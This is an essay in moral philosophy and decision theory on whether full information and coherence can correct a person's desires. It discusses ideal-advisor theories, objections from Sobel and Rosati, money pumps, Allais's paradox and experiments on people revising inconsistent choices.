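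Brandt can't dismiss the facts about digestion as irrelevant if Piper reads him correctly. On Piper's reading, information is relevant to a desire if and only if it causally affects the desire. The facts about digestion extinguish the man's desire for company at dinner, so they are relevant by definition. The definition also wrongly excludes some information. Piper imagines someone whose desire for alcoholic oblivion doesn't change when he reads what alcohol does to the liver. On this definition, the medical facts are irrelevant to whether his desire is rational because they don't affect it, and nobody can criticize him for failing to take them seriously.

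Sobel's emphasis on what the option would be like gives a better account of which facts are relevant. At an ordinary dinner, the man enjoys the food and conversation without thinking about anyone's intestines. An accurate forecast would represent the dinner that way, so the vivid pictures make his forecast less accurate. Railton observes that we sometimes doubt our desires because we suspect that a few salient features of a thing have captivated us. Idealization can cause the same problem if it makes some facts more vivid than others. One could try to make everything equally vivid, including the jokes and the wine, but his disgust may still outweigh the rest.

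Railton's theory allows a different reply, because it asks what the informed man would want for his actual self, not for himself. The man's informed counterpart may be unable to face another dinner party and still want his actual self to go, knowing he will have a good time. But Railton admits that the counterpart may find it psychologically impossible to set his own desires aside completely. He calls this a measurement problem, because giving someone the information needed to discover his interests may disturb the psychology we wanted to learn about. He thinks we need a "perturbation theory" to allow for the interference.

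To correct for interference, we need to distinguish it from genuine discovery. A woman who stops wanting to eat meat after vividly imagining a slaughterhouse is like the man who goes off dinner parties in that both had some idea of the facts beforehand and both end up disgusted. But if she already cared about the suffering of animals, what she imagined is relevant to something that matters to her, and we can reasonably call the change a correction. The man had no similar concern to which the facts about digestion were relevant.

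This suggests that a fact corrects a preference when it bears on something the person already cares about. The test suits the drug case and most of Lonnie's, where the person has the relevant ends before getting the information. It is harder to apply to the hermit. If he comes to dread solitude after fully imagining it, he may have discovered how much he had always cared about other people, or the exercise may have frightened him into caring. His earlier concerns may not determine which has happened.

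## Whether a fully informed self can speak for the actual person

Someone wants to see a film tonight but doesn't know when it starts. She would benefit from looking up the time, but a fully informed version of her would have no desire to, because that version already knows it. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) use this case in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* to show that a person and her informed counterpart have different needs.

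The informed self may also want things that would be no use to the actual person. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving complicated theorems. The informed self would love to work on a hard problem, but that desire has little bearing on what would make the labourer's own life go well.

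### The conditional fallacy

Theories that give the wrong verdict about the filmgoer commit what philosophers call the conditional fallacy. They analyse a claim about the actual person by means of a conditional:

> Looking up the times is good for A if and only if A would want to look them up if she were fully informed.

Looking up the times is good for A only because she doesn't know them. If we suppose that she is fully informed, we remove the ignorance that made it good for her. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, describes the same problem for theories of reasons. People can have reason to seek information or to become more rational, but a fully informed and fully rational person would want to do neither. The problem arises for any benefit that depends on a defect the idealization removes.

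### Following an example and taking advice

Railton's solution keeps the fully informed person as the judge but changes the question. In a passage quoted in Metapsychology's review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton says we should ask a person's fully informed version, A+, "what he would want his nonidealized self A to want". Lonnie-Plus answered a question of this kind when he recommended clear fluids for Lonnie. Similarly, the filmgoer's counterpart knows when the film starts and that the filmgoer doesn't, and would want her to look it up. Rosati's *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) calls such a counterpart an "Ideal Advisor".

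Michael Smith drew a similar distinction for reasons for action. On the *example model*, I have reason to do what a fully rational version of me would want to do. On the *advice model*, I have reason to do what that version would want *me* to do, given my circumstances. Smith adapted Gary Watson's case of a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake her opponent's hand. But the actual player is so angry that if she went over, she would smash her opponent in the face with the racquet. Knowing this, the fully rational version would want her to leave the court and calm down.

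| Person | What the idealized self would want to do | What she would want the actual person to do |
|---|---|---|
| Filmgoer who doesn't know the times | Go to the film without checking | Look up the times |
| Furious squash player | Shake her opponent's hand | Leave the court and calm down |
| Wine drinker with an untrained palate | Buy the expensive wine | Buy something cheaper |

(The wine drinker is Shemmer's. His informed self has tasted many good wines, but knows that he would not enjoy an expensive one enough to justify the price.)

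The advice model avoids the conditional fallacy in these cases because A+'s advice is about A's situation, which doesn't change when A+ is given information. The model can even allow for things that are good for A only while he remains ignorant. If A's friends are planning a surprise party, A+ knows about it and can want A not to find out.

Tubert objects to dropping the advisor and asking what the squash player would do if she deliberated soundly with her limitations held fixed. The objection is that the player's anger is one of those limitations and stops her from deliberating soundly, so we would have to imagine her deliberating soundly and unsoundly at once. The advice model avoids this contradiction by having the advisor deliberate on behalf of the angry player.

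Robert Johnson objected that the advice model loses the connection between reasons and motivation. The rational counterpart wants the squash player to leave the court but has no need to leave it herself, and the player may not want to go. So possibly no one is motivated to do what the player supposedly has reason to do. Tubert responds by requiring the advisor to take account of the player's capacities and basic desires, so that the player could act on any reason she has, even if she does not. The objection is less serious for theories of well-being, because clear fluids can be good for Lonnie even if it never occurs to him to drink them.

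### What the advisor has to go on

An advisor must take some of A's desires as given and disregard others. In one of Tubert's examples, Irina's craving for pickles gives her a reason to eat some, so her advisor should respect it. But the advisor of the man who mistakes petrol for gin should not respect his desire to drink what is in the glass. Tubert therefore distinguishes *motivated* desires, which a person has on the basis of other desires, from *unmotivated* ones. The advisor treats A's unmotivated desires as part of the circumstances. He discounts a motivated desire if only a false belief or faulty reasoning connects it to A's unmotivated desires.

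This distinction works well for the petrol case but leaves the bride's unresolved. If she wants to marry her sweetheart for its own sake, her desire is unmotivated even though it depends on a false belief. Tubert thinks advisors are unlikely to recommend acting on such desires. However, her example is a desire for a round square, which nobody can satisfy, whereas the bride can marry her sweetheart.

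Shemmer is more worried about the advisor's own motives. If John wants his neighbour to clean their common path more often, it doesn't follow that doing so would be good for the neighbour. The wishes of A+, the fully informed version of A, might be no better a guide to what is good for A. If A+ wanted a life of leisure for himself and a life of hard work for A, we would suspect him of wanting to see A suffer. We could stipulate that A+ is benevolent towards A, but that means he intends to promote A's well-being, which the theory was supposed to define.

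Railton's treatment of Lonnie suggests a solution. Lonnie-Plus has to say what he would want to want if he were in Lonnie's condition, so he advises as someone who would have to live with the result. His ordinary concern for himself can then take the place of benevolence. We would still have to exclude any wish to sacrifice his own good, but every informed-desire theory of well-being needs a restriction like this.

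When the informed self imagines being in his actual self's condition, it is unclear how much of his own outlook he should keep. Shemmer describes an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require, and who now wants his actual self to convert too. If he keeps his new faith while imagining the actual self's life, he may recommend something that the actual self has no reason to accept. If he sets the faith aside, he needs a rule for deciding what else to set aside. Shemmer proposes that what would be unreasonable for the actual self to do should limit what the informed self can justifiably want for him.

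### The same fact in words and pictures

The advice model also assumes that full information would leave A+ with a definite set of desires. Velleman argued against Brandt that it might not, because we can represent the same facts in many media, and their effect on our desires may depend on the medium.

The patient choosing between two drugs can illustrate this. Suppose the true risk of drug A's side effect is 10%. If she reads an accurate description of the side effect and values it at −20, as before, she prefers drug A, at 7, to drug B, at 5. Now suppose that she watches an accurate film of someone suffering the side effect instead, and afterwards values it at −50. Drug A is then worth only

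> 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4,

and she prefers B. Neither the leaflet nor the film misinforms her, and the probability is the same in both cases.

The theory fails if, as Velleman objects, equally true representations can lead the same person to different desires and nothing makes one representation the right one to use. Sobel's later view, that information should show what an option would really be like, gives a partial answer. If the film shows how bad the side effect would be for her, then the leaflet left her underinformed and −50 is the better figure. But a film of one unlucky patient may also make her give a 10% risk too much weight. We could show her ten films, nine of them uneventful, though it is unclear whether she should watch them all or just remember the 10% figure. We also cannot choose a medium simply because it is the most vivid, since vivid pictures of digestion can put a man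 off dinner without correcting any mistake.

### Experiences that exclude one another

Sobel defended idealization in his 2009 paper, but he had earlier argued that its most ambitious form is unworkable. His target in Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, was the claim that a person's well-being corresponds to the preferences she would have if she were fully informed. The main argument runs roughly as follows:

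1. Some lives can be evaluated accurately only by someone who has experienced them.
2. Experiencing one life can make a person unable to experience another as she otherwise would have.
3. A fully informed advisor must be able to evaluate accurately every life open to A.
4. So there may be no possible advisor who is fully informed.

Sobel's example of a first kiss shows why the second premise is plausible. Suppose A has never kissed anyone, and her advisor has to learn what a first kiss would be like for her. If the advisor has already lived through several of A's possible love affairs, the advisor can no longer have a first kiss. The advisor could begin with a first kiss, but A's possible lives contain many different first kisses, and the advisor can experience only one of them as a first. The same problem arises for other experiences whose character depends on innocence or surprise.

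Sobel considered avoiding this problem with an amnesia model. The advisor would live one of A's possible lives, forget it completely, live the next one, and so on, so that a first kiss would feel like a first kiss in every life. At the end she would recover all her memories and compare the lives.

According to Muehlhauser and Williamson, Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be unlike living it, so the advisor might misjudge the innocent kiss now that she remembers hundreds of others. His second objection was that the procedure might drive her insane. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone similar enough to A to set the standard for A's good would go mad. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument on the forum LessWrong, dismisses the worry about madness as obvious anthropomorphism. We can imagine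 a mind that would cope, but it might have little in common with A's.

Sobel also suggested that an advisor who had enjoyed near-perfection might think A's limited life so poor that A would be better off dead. In a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a writer who is apparently the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that this is because people judge outcomes as gains or losses from their own position and weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. This doesn't seem to be enough to produce Sobel's result. Suppose that death counts as 0, A's life as 10 and the advisor's as 100. If the advisor doubles her losses, A's life counts as −180 and death as −200, so she still prefers that A should live. She would wrongly prefer death for A if she treated A's life as a loss and death as neutral.

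To answer the main argument, a defender of full information has to show that the first or second premise is false. Anton Tupa, in a 2006 dissertation that Gwern discusses, rejects the first. He holds that an advisor could assess a life by knowing facts about it, without adopting the point of view of the person living it, and he doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. The comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's post adds that living a life doesn't guarantee a correct judgment of it. A person might think heroin is a wonderful idea once addicted, but that is no reason to give her the drug. This example shows that experience can distort judgment, but not that we can judge a life without it. It is hard to say, for instance, which facts would make up for never having had a first kiss.

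### An advisor who no longer shares the person's outlook

Even if an advisor could acquire all this information, A might not care what the advisor recommends. Rosati argued that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* expresses a similar intuition, that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own.

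Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, explains how full information could break the connection between a person and her fully informed self. Suppose A freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her fully informed advisor has to empathize with them. But if A lacks empathy, the advisor's wishes may not move her. Similarly, a person who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of him would like him to.

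This objection works only if A's good must connect with what she cares about and full information can give her advisor concerns to which she is indifferent. Rosati makes the related claim that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations and therefore leave out her ideals of the kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu disagrees, counting these ideals among the person's motivations. If A wishes she were kinder, she has a reason of her own to listen to an advisor who feels what her friends feel, but Beaulieu's reply doesn't help if she has no such wish.

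Rosati was unsure how far the objection went. Shemmer reports that she did not require the informed person to be the same person as the actual one in the ordinary sense. She thought we can grant authority to the informed standpoint as long as it addresses the concerns that led us to seek it. (Her two-tier internalism, which explains in more detail how a person's good must connect with her concerns, is better discussed with attempts to justify idealization.) Idealization also may not cause the alienation. *Ideals From A Distance*, a dissertation defending the practice, argues that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for alienating advice. The reluctant addict feels alienated from a desire he actually has, and the man with the petrol would hardly feel alienated from advice to put down the glass.

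Rosati's second argument is that the idea of an Ideal Advisor is incoherent. In Norlin's example, a person can try liquorice and peach ice cream without changing who she is. But to fully appreciate a life of sympathetic attention to others, or one of resolute obtuseness, she would have to be a certain sort of person to start with. An advisor who could appreciate both lives might be so changeable that she had no personality of her own from which to prefer one. The theory withstands this argument if someone can fully appreciate a way of life without becoming the sort of person who lives it. Beaulieu thought that a good enough memory would make this possible. Norlin says Rosati shows only that imagining such a person leads to vexing problems, not that she could not exist.

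Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions and argues that no single theory can adequately accommodate both. The motivational intuition is that what is good for a person should be able to engage her own motives. The epistemic intuition is that someone who knows more is better placed to judge what is good for her. The earlier examples suggest how these could conflict, since giving the advisor more experience and a wider emotional range makes her a better judge but also makes her less like A. To survive Loeb's objection, the theory needs an advisor who knows enough to satisfy the epistemic intuition and is still enough like A to satisfy the motivational one. One could instead abandon an intuition, but without the motivational one the theory starts to look like an appeal to expert opinion, and without the epistemic one there is little reason to move beyond actual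 desires.

### Judging fewer lives, with less information

Some replies try to make the advisor's task easier. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 thesis that Gwern also describes, has the advisor compare lives two at a time and uses a points system to deal with ties and circular rankings. Ten possible lives require forty-five comparisons, but the advisor never has to hold more than two lives in mind. Campbell accepts that the comparisons will be rough, and points out that nobody can compare ice creams perfectly either. Comparing lives in pairs helps if the difficulty is the number of lives, but not if the two lives in a pair exclude each other, as a sympathetic life and an obtuse one seem to.

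Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest simulating many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths of development. Some of these versions would form a parliament that votes on what she should do and makes trades. The suggestion applies coherent extrapolated volition to one person. This is Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligent AI should take its goals from what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. No member of the parliament has to live every life, so the objections to amnesia do not arise. The worry that the advisors might think her better off dead remains. It is also unclear how to choose the members, because a random selection would produce a mad parliament if most of the possible versions are mad.

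Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that no member could compare her own life with every other, and that this might be fatal to an account of what personal value *is*. But they only want a method an AI could use to find out, with reasonable accuracy, what is of value to someone. The parliament's votes would therefore indicate what is good for the person without making it good. This is a sensible aim for anyone designing a machine, but it doesn't help a subjectivist explain what makes something good for a person, because she still has to identify what the parliament is trying to get right.

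A theorist can instead require less information. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if full information means knowing everything about one's options. If it meant knowing everything the person is capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the theory. Rosati herself describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Murphy likewise suggests that a more modest requirement might escape both Rosati's and Sobel's criticisms.

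However, a general theory of well-being that lowers the requirement to what the person could have known leaves out harms that nobody could have discovered in her lifetime. Brandt's limit to the science of the day has the same problem.

Correcting a particular mistake takes much less than either theory requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* mentions, alongside full information, the weaker condition that a person have no relevant false beliefs. The man who mistakes petrol for gin can meet this condition by learning one fact, and he will probably put down the glass whether he reads the label or smells the contents. He doesn't need to know what drinking petrol is like, and none of the four objections gives him a reason to keep drinking.

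The hermit is more exposed to these problems, because what he lacks is experience. A few months alone might teach him a good deal about solitude without making him forget what company is like, and that may be enough to correct a romantic picture of the hermit's life. But if the life would gradually change what he enjoys and cares about, a short trial cannot show him how it would seem to the person he would become. Once he had become that person, he might no longer be able to judge a sociable life as he would now.

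## Preferences that contradict one another

Information alone cannot remove every defect in a person's preferences. Suppose a woman is choosing between three flats. She has lived in all of them, so she knows everything about them that matters to her.

| Flat | Size | Monthly rent |
|---|---|---|
| X | 60 m² | 1,100 |
| Y | 55 m² | 1,050 |
| Z | 50 m² | 1,000 |

When two rents differ by only 50, she ignores the difference and takes the larger flat. But she cares more about a difference of 100 than about ten square metres. She therefore prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but Z to X. None of these preferences rests on a false belief, and each seems sensible by itself. Together they form a cycle, which violates transitivity, the requirement that anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefer X to Z.

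Cycles like this occur in experiments. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes a 1969 finding by Amos Tversky that undergraduates often made intransitive choices but endorsed transitivity when someone pointed out what they had done.

### The money pump

A trader could exploit the woman's preferences. Suppose she starts with flat X and would pay 1 for each swap to a flat she prefers.

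1. She prefers Z to X, so she pays 1 to swap X for Z.
2. She prefers Y to Z, so she pays 1 to swap Z for Y.
3. She prefers X to Y, so she pays 1 to swap Y for X.

She is back in flat X with 3 less than she had at the start, although she preferred each new flat to the one she gave up. The trader can repeat the same trades with her. Philosophers call this a money pump.

### Frames and delays

People's preferences can also conflict when the same options are described differently. The textbook chapter *Laboratory Experiments* presents Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Programme A would save 200 people, while programme B has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In a second version, 400 people will die under programme C, while programme D has a one-third chance that nobody will die and a two-thirds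 chance that all 600 will. A and C are the same programme, as are B and D, yet 72% of participants chose A in the first version and only 22% chose C in the second.

Different people answered the two versions, so the figures don't directly show that anyone had contradictory preferences. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of their members would have chosen A in one version and D in the other.

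Other preferences reverse as time passes. Suppose a man values a future payment by dividing it by one plus the number of days he has to wait. He can have 60 in ten days or 100 in eleven days. Today the payments are worth about 5.5 and 8.3 to him, so he prefers to wait for the larger one. On the tenth day, the 60 is worth 60 and the 100 is worth only 50, so he takes the smaller payment, although he has learned nothing new. His preferences are consistent at any one moment, unlike those of the woman with the flats, but he will not carry out his original plan unless he binds himself to it.

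### Defeating one's own aims

The money pump suggests an argument for correcting cycles. The woman would rather have flat X and her money than flat X and 3 less, but acting on her other preferences leaves her with flat X and 3 less, which she could have avoided by doing nothing. This argument should appeal to a subjectivist because it judges her preferences by something she wants, rather than by an outside standard of which flat is best.

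An obvious reply is that she can refuse the trades. Suppose she knows that the trader will make the three offers in order and will leave as soon as she refuses one. She can then reason backwards:

- If she gets as far as Y, she will pay for the last swap and end up with X and 3 less.
- When she holds Z, she is therefore really choosing between keeping Z, having paid 1, and ending up with X, having paid 3. She prefers Z to X anyway, so she refuses the second trade.
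- At the start, she is really choosing between X and Z with 1 less. She prefers Z, so she accepts the first trade and stops there.

She ends up with something she prefers to what she had, although her preferences are still cyclic. But Wlodek Rabinowicz (2000) described a more persistent trader, who keeps making offers after a refusal and can exploit even someone who looks ahead.

But few people meet such a trader. If the only problem with the woman's preferences is that someone might exploit them, she could avoid anyone who offers to swap flats for a fee. It might also be useful to change a preference that contains no mistake, for instance if somebody offered her a large bribe to stop liking large flats. The money pump is more convincing as a way to show that her preferences conflict. She wants to keep her money, but she can act on some of her other preferences only by giving it away.

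### Having no way to choose

A second argument works without a trader. Suppose all three flats are available on the same day and the woman must take one. She prefers Z to X, Y to Z, and X to Y, so whichever flat she takes, she would rather have another. A subjectivist can't say which flat is best for her, because these preferences are the only evidence.

People often lack a ranking of their options without being incoherent. Someone may be unable to compare a career in music with one in medicine, so her preferences, like those of the woman with the cycle, don't settle which to choose. But whichever career she chooses, she won't prefer the other, whereas the woman with the cycle will prefer some other flat whichever one she takes.

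The argument has less force when she doesn't face all three options. If only X and Y are available, her preferences give a clear answer, and the cycle seems harmless. It also doesn't identify which of her preferences is wrong. When Williams's man learns that the glass contains petrol, we know which desire to discard, but here we know only that the three preferences cannot all guide her choice. (There are several ways to break a cycle, and choosing between them is a separate task.)

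Some apparent conflicts also disappear once we describe the options properly. Amartya Sen discussed a polite guest who takes a slice of cake when there is a larger one on the plate, but would leave the same slice if it were the largest. The guest also cares about not seeming greedy, so taking the slice when it is the largest is a different option for him from taking it when it isn't, and his choices don't conflict. We should check for an explanation of this kind before deciding that someone's preferences conflict. But we can't treat every difference in circumstances as creating a new option, because then we could explain away every cycle and transitivity would rule nothing out.

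### Savage's second thoughts

Leonard Savage, whose axioms are still the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, once found a conflict in his own preferences. In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais asked him over lunch in Paris to choose between some lotteries. In the version Savage later published, the prize depends on which of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
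|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, but prefer D to C. Savage did too. But tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. If we ignore those tickets, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D.

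The independence axiom requires us to ignore outcomes that both options share. Savage found this persuasive and changed his second preference from D to C. He wrote that he had "corrected an error", in a passage that *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022) uses as its epigraph. He admitted that in one sense entirely subjective preferences cannot be in error, but thought that in a subtler sense they can. Allais believed the original preferences were reasonable and saw no need to change them.

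### Do people want to correct their own choices?

In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would agree with Savage. They gave 29 people a hypothetical version of Allais's problem, showed each person an argument against the position they had taken, and let them choose again. Violating the axiom was still the most common response. In a second experiment, Slovic and Tversky had participants read arguments on both sides before facing Allais's problem. Participants rated the argument against independence as more compelling, but most then obeyed the axiom. Benjamin and colleagues describe these results as puzzling.

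Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted to know which rules people endorse before anyone shows them that they have broken one. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and three stages:

1. Participants looked at six rules of rational choice, illustrated with coloured circles. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves.
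2. They chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them.
3. If someone had broken a rule she had selected, she saw the rule and her choices side by side. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

All of these decisions could affect how much money participants received. To check whether people were just agreeing with any rule they were shown, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, was that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer C to A.

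About 85% of participants selected each of the real rules, compared with about 10% for the opposites. But people who selected a rule were no less likely to break it. Here is what they did when they saw the conflict, for four of the rules and overall:

| Rule | Number of violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
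| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All the opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(In the remaining cases, people changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices in a way that still broke the rule. The rule about irrelevant alternatives is that someone who picks X from a set of three options should also pick X when one of the others is gone. Dominance is the rule that you should choose a lottery if it gives you a better chance of exceeding any given prize.)

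Nielsen and Rehbeck count a violation as a mistake if the person would not maintain it after fully understanding the rule and her choices. By that definition, many of these violations were mistakes. Some of the violations that people didn't revise may also have been mistakes. The revision rate was low for dominance, even though 90% of participants chose that rule, more than chose any other, and it is hard to see why anyone would deliberately take the worse lottery. People may not have understood how they had broken the rule. They may also have been getting tired, since they left 31% of conflicts unrevised at their first opportunity and 40% at their last.

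The evidence on independence is weaker than it appears from the overall figures. In an online experiment with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, but also changed them to fit its opposite in 31%. Participants who did worse than average on a test of cognitive reflection were more likely to change their choices (36%) than to drop the rule (17%). Those who did better than average were about as likely to change their choices (27%) as to drop the rule (30%).

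This last result matters if some people's judgments should count for more than others'. Mongin (2019) proposes first using people's reflective judgments to identify those who are rational, and then looking at which rules they endorse. He thinks their endorsement supports a rule in a way that ordinary choices can't. A ten-question test is a crude way to identify rational people, but those who did well on it did not clearly agree with Savage.

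### Reconsidering retirement savings

Benjamin and colleagues gave 596 Cornell students hypothetical choices between retirement investments, and presented the same investments in several ways. They didn't ask the students to endorse any rules. If a student's choices conflicted, the researchers showed them to her together, and she could say that it made sense for them to differ. If her choices formed a cycle, the researchers asked whether she would like to rank the options, and she could decline.

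The researchers invited some of the students back two to four weeks later, and 237 came. These students revised 72.9% of their cycles and 46.0% of their other inconsistencies. When asked to reconsider choices that were already consistent, they changed only 1.9%, so they weren't changing their answers merely because someone had asked. By the end of the second session, cycles had fallen from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%.

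Before making their choices, the students read about Ian Trantivi, a game-show winner who prefers the first of three piles of prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More than half said they could imagine having cyclic preferences like these. When students declined to rank their own options, the most common reason was that they didn't know what they preferred (45.6%). Only 15.0% of refusals were because the options seemed equally good.

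Their reasons for revising other inconsistencies are harder to interpret. In 45.7% of cases, students said they had made a mistake when they first chose, but in 38.4%, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret both answers as endorsing the rule, because deliberation may have helped the students understand their preferences. The second answer could also mean that the experiment gave them new preferences. If the procedure was uncovering preferences they already had, their final choices in the two sessions should agree more than their first choices did. Agreement rose only slightly, from 68.1% to 72.2%.

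One kind of inconsistency didn't become less common. Some students' choices at a later stage of an investment plan depended on whether they had turned down a safe option earlier, even though it was no longer available. Its rate was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Perhaps these students cared about what they had given up, as Sen's guest cared about which other slices were on the plate.

### Which rules people stand by

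*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that experimenters have used two methods. Nielsen and Rehbeck begin with abstract rules, while others present people with arguments about the choices they have made. This difference may explain some of the disagreement about independence, since a rule can look attractive until someone sees what it requires in a particular case.

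People's willingness to revise their choices to fit a rule also depends on the rule. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time and found only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, for which people were reliably more likely to revise in favour of the rule than in favour of its opposite. They repeated the test for irrelevant alternatives with 451 new participants and found the same pattern, with smaller effects. They also report that violations of independence again persisted in recent experiments using arguments like Slovic and Tversky's.

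For some of the other rules, there may have been too little evidence. People revised 79% of their violations of a rule requiring them to make the same choice each time, but there were only seven violations of the opposite rule for comparison. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people don't notice when they have broken the more complicated rules. Still, the experiments support correcting cyclical preferences much more strongly than correcting Allais's preferences.

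A subjectivist can use these results because wanting one's choices to follow a rule is a favouring attitude. When someone endorses transitivity and then revises her cyclic preferences, the correction is based on what she wants. But an attitude towards a rule doesn't automatically take priority over an attitude towards a particular option. In 13% of the conflicts, Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants kept their choices and dropped the rule. And if someone understands transitivity, dislikes it and keeps her cyclic preferences, the subjectivist has no such attitude to appeal to.

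### The perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden question whether inconsistent preferences have to involve a mistake. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), they criticise economists who treat an ordinary person as if he had a perfectly rational agent inside him and would have consistent preferences if psychological errors didn't interfere.

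Infante and his co-authors' main example is a man called Joe, who chooses cake if it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit if the fruit is at the front. To test whether he must really prefer one or the other, they imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings and desires but reasons perfectly, pays attention to everything relevant and has complete self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly what cake and fruit are like and how they will affect his health, but seeing the cake first may still make him want it more. Logic doesn't determine how much he should want cake, or require him to want it equally wherever it stands. If his preference still depends on the display, we can't blame Joe's on bad reasoning.

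This is a good argument against assuming that anyone who reasons well must have consistent preferences. It works less well for the disease problem. SuperReasoner would see that programmes A and C are the same, as are B and D, so if he preferred A to B and D to C, he would prefer each programme to the other. Joe's two preferences, by contrast, concern situations that differ, though perhaps not in a way he thinks should matter.

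Daniel Hausman replied that economists can talk about a person's underlying preferences without believing in a rational agent hidden inside that person. In a passage quoted by Benjamin and colleagues, he describes purified preferences as an account of what matters most to the person, which the person "can affirm or dispute". If asked, Joe might say that he cares about his health and that the position of the cake shouldn't affect what he eats, which would give him his own reason to correct his choice. Hausman acknowledges that it would be a problem if we couldn't learn about such preferences from what people do, and Benjamin and colleagues offer their procedure as one way to learn about them.

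Douglas Bernheim's approach, which Benjamin and colleagues also discuss, is to defer to decisions in which the person processed the relevant information well. This lets an economist reject a choice based on a misunderstanding without assuming that the remaining choices will all agree. Neither reply shows that Joe must have a single preference between cake and fruit. If he reflects and says he likes whichever looks more tempting at the time, there may be nothing to correct.

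### Can coherence require more?

Avoiding cycles is a modest requirement, because it doesn't rule out wanting any particular thing. Some philosophers have hoped that coherence could also limit what we want. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that good deliberation includes trying to make our desires systematically justifiable. We look for more general desires that would explain and justify our specific ones, much as we look for general principles behind our moral judgments. For example, a woman who wants to help her neighbour, her colleague and a stranger on the train might come to want to help people in need. This new desire would help unify the others, and might lead her to care about people abroad. Smith thought that if we all did this perfectly, we would end up wanting the same things in the same circumstances.

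Julia Markovits uses coherence to argue that immoral action is irrational. Sobel (2016), in *Is Subjectivism Incoherent?*, divides the argument of her book *Moral Reason* (2014) into four steps:

1. What someone values after deliberating rationally gives her reasons.
2. She must be able to explain why her valuing something has this effect.
3. It is not an adequate explanation that what she values gives *her* reasons and what you value gives *you* reasons.
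4. The only coherent explanation is that her ends matter because she matters. But other people matter in the same way, so their ends also give her reasons.

Markovits thinks it would be arbitrary and dogmatic to hold unrelated ends, such as eating pomegranates and playing Parcheesi, with no deeper account of why they matter. Sobel replies that "incoherent" can mean either inconsistent or insufficiently systematic. A person with a jumble of unrelated interests doesn't contradict herself, even if she would be better off with a more orderly set. He allows that there may be ways to be irrational without being inconsistent, but thinks anyone who proposes one has to show that it involves failing to pursue what the person really values, or what she would want after a proper idealization.

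Sobel's main objection is to the third step. A subjectivist can explain that anyone who rationally values a thing thereby has a reason to pursue it. This explanation applies to everyone, and other people can understand and accept it. Markovits says that someone who cared only about stamp collecting would lack humility if she dismissed what everyone else values. Sobel agrees if the collector thinks that stamps are valuable for everybody and that nobody else's interests count. But the collector can consistently think that stamps give her reasons and that music gives her neighbour reasons.

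His criterion also helps assess Smith's proposal. The woman who helps people on the train may discover that she had always cared about people in need, in which case helping people abroad serves a concern she already had. But if she just likes her neighbour and felt sorry for the stranger, adopting a general desire gives her a new aim. Its only benefit is to make her aims tidier, which she might not care about. The argument against cycles is stronger because someone with cyclic preferences cannot act on all of them, whereas she can act on many unrelated desires.

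### Pain on future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example of a strange but apparently coherent preference comes from *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonizing operation next Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows the operation will hurt as much on Tuesday as it would on any other day, and when Tuesday arrives he will hate the pain as much as anyone. Parfit thought this preference was plainly irrational, since the day of the week is no reason to care less about agony.

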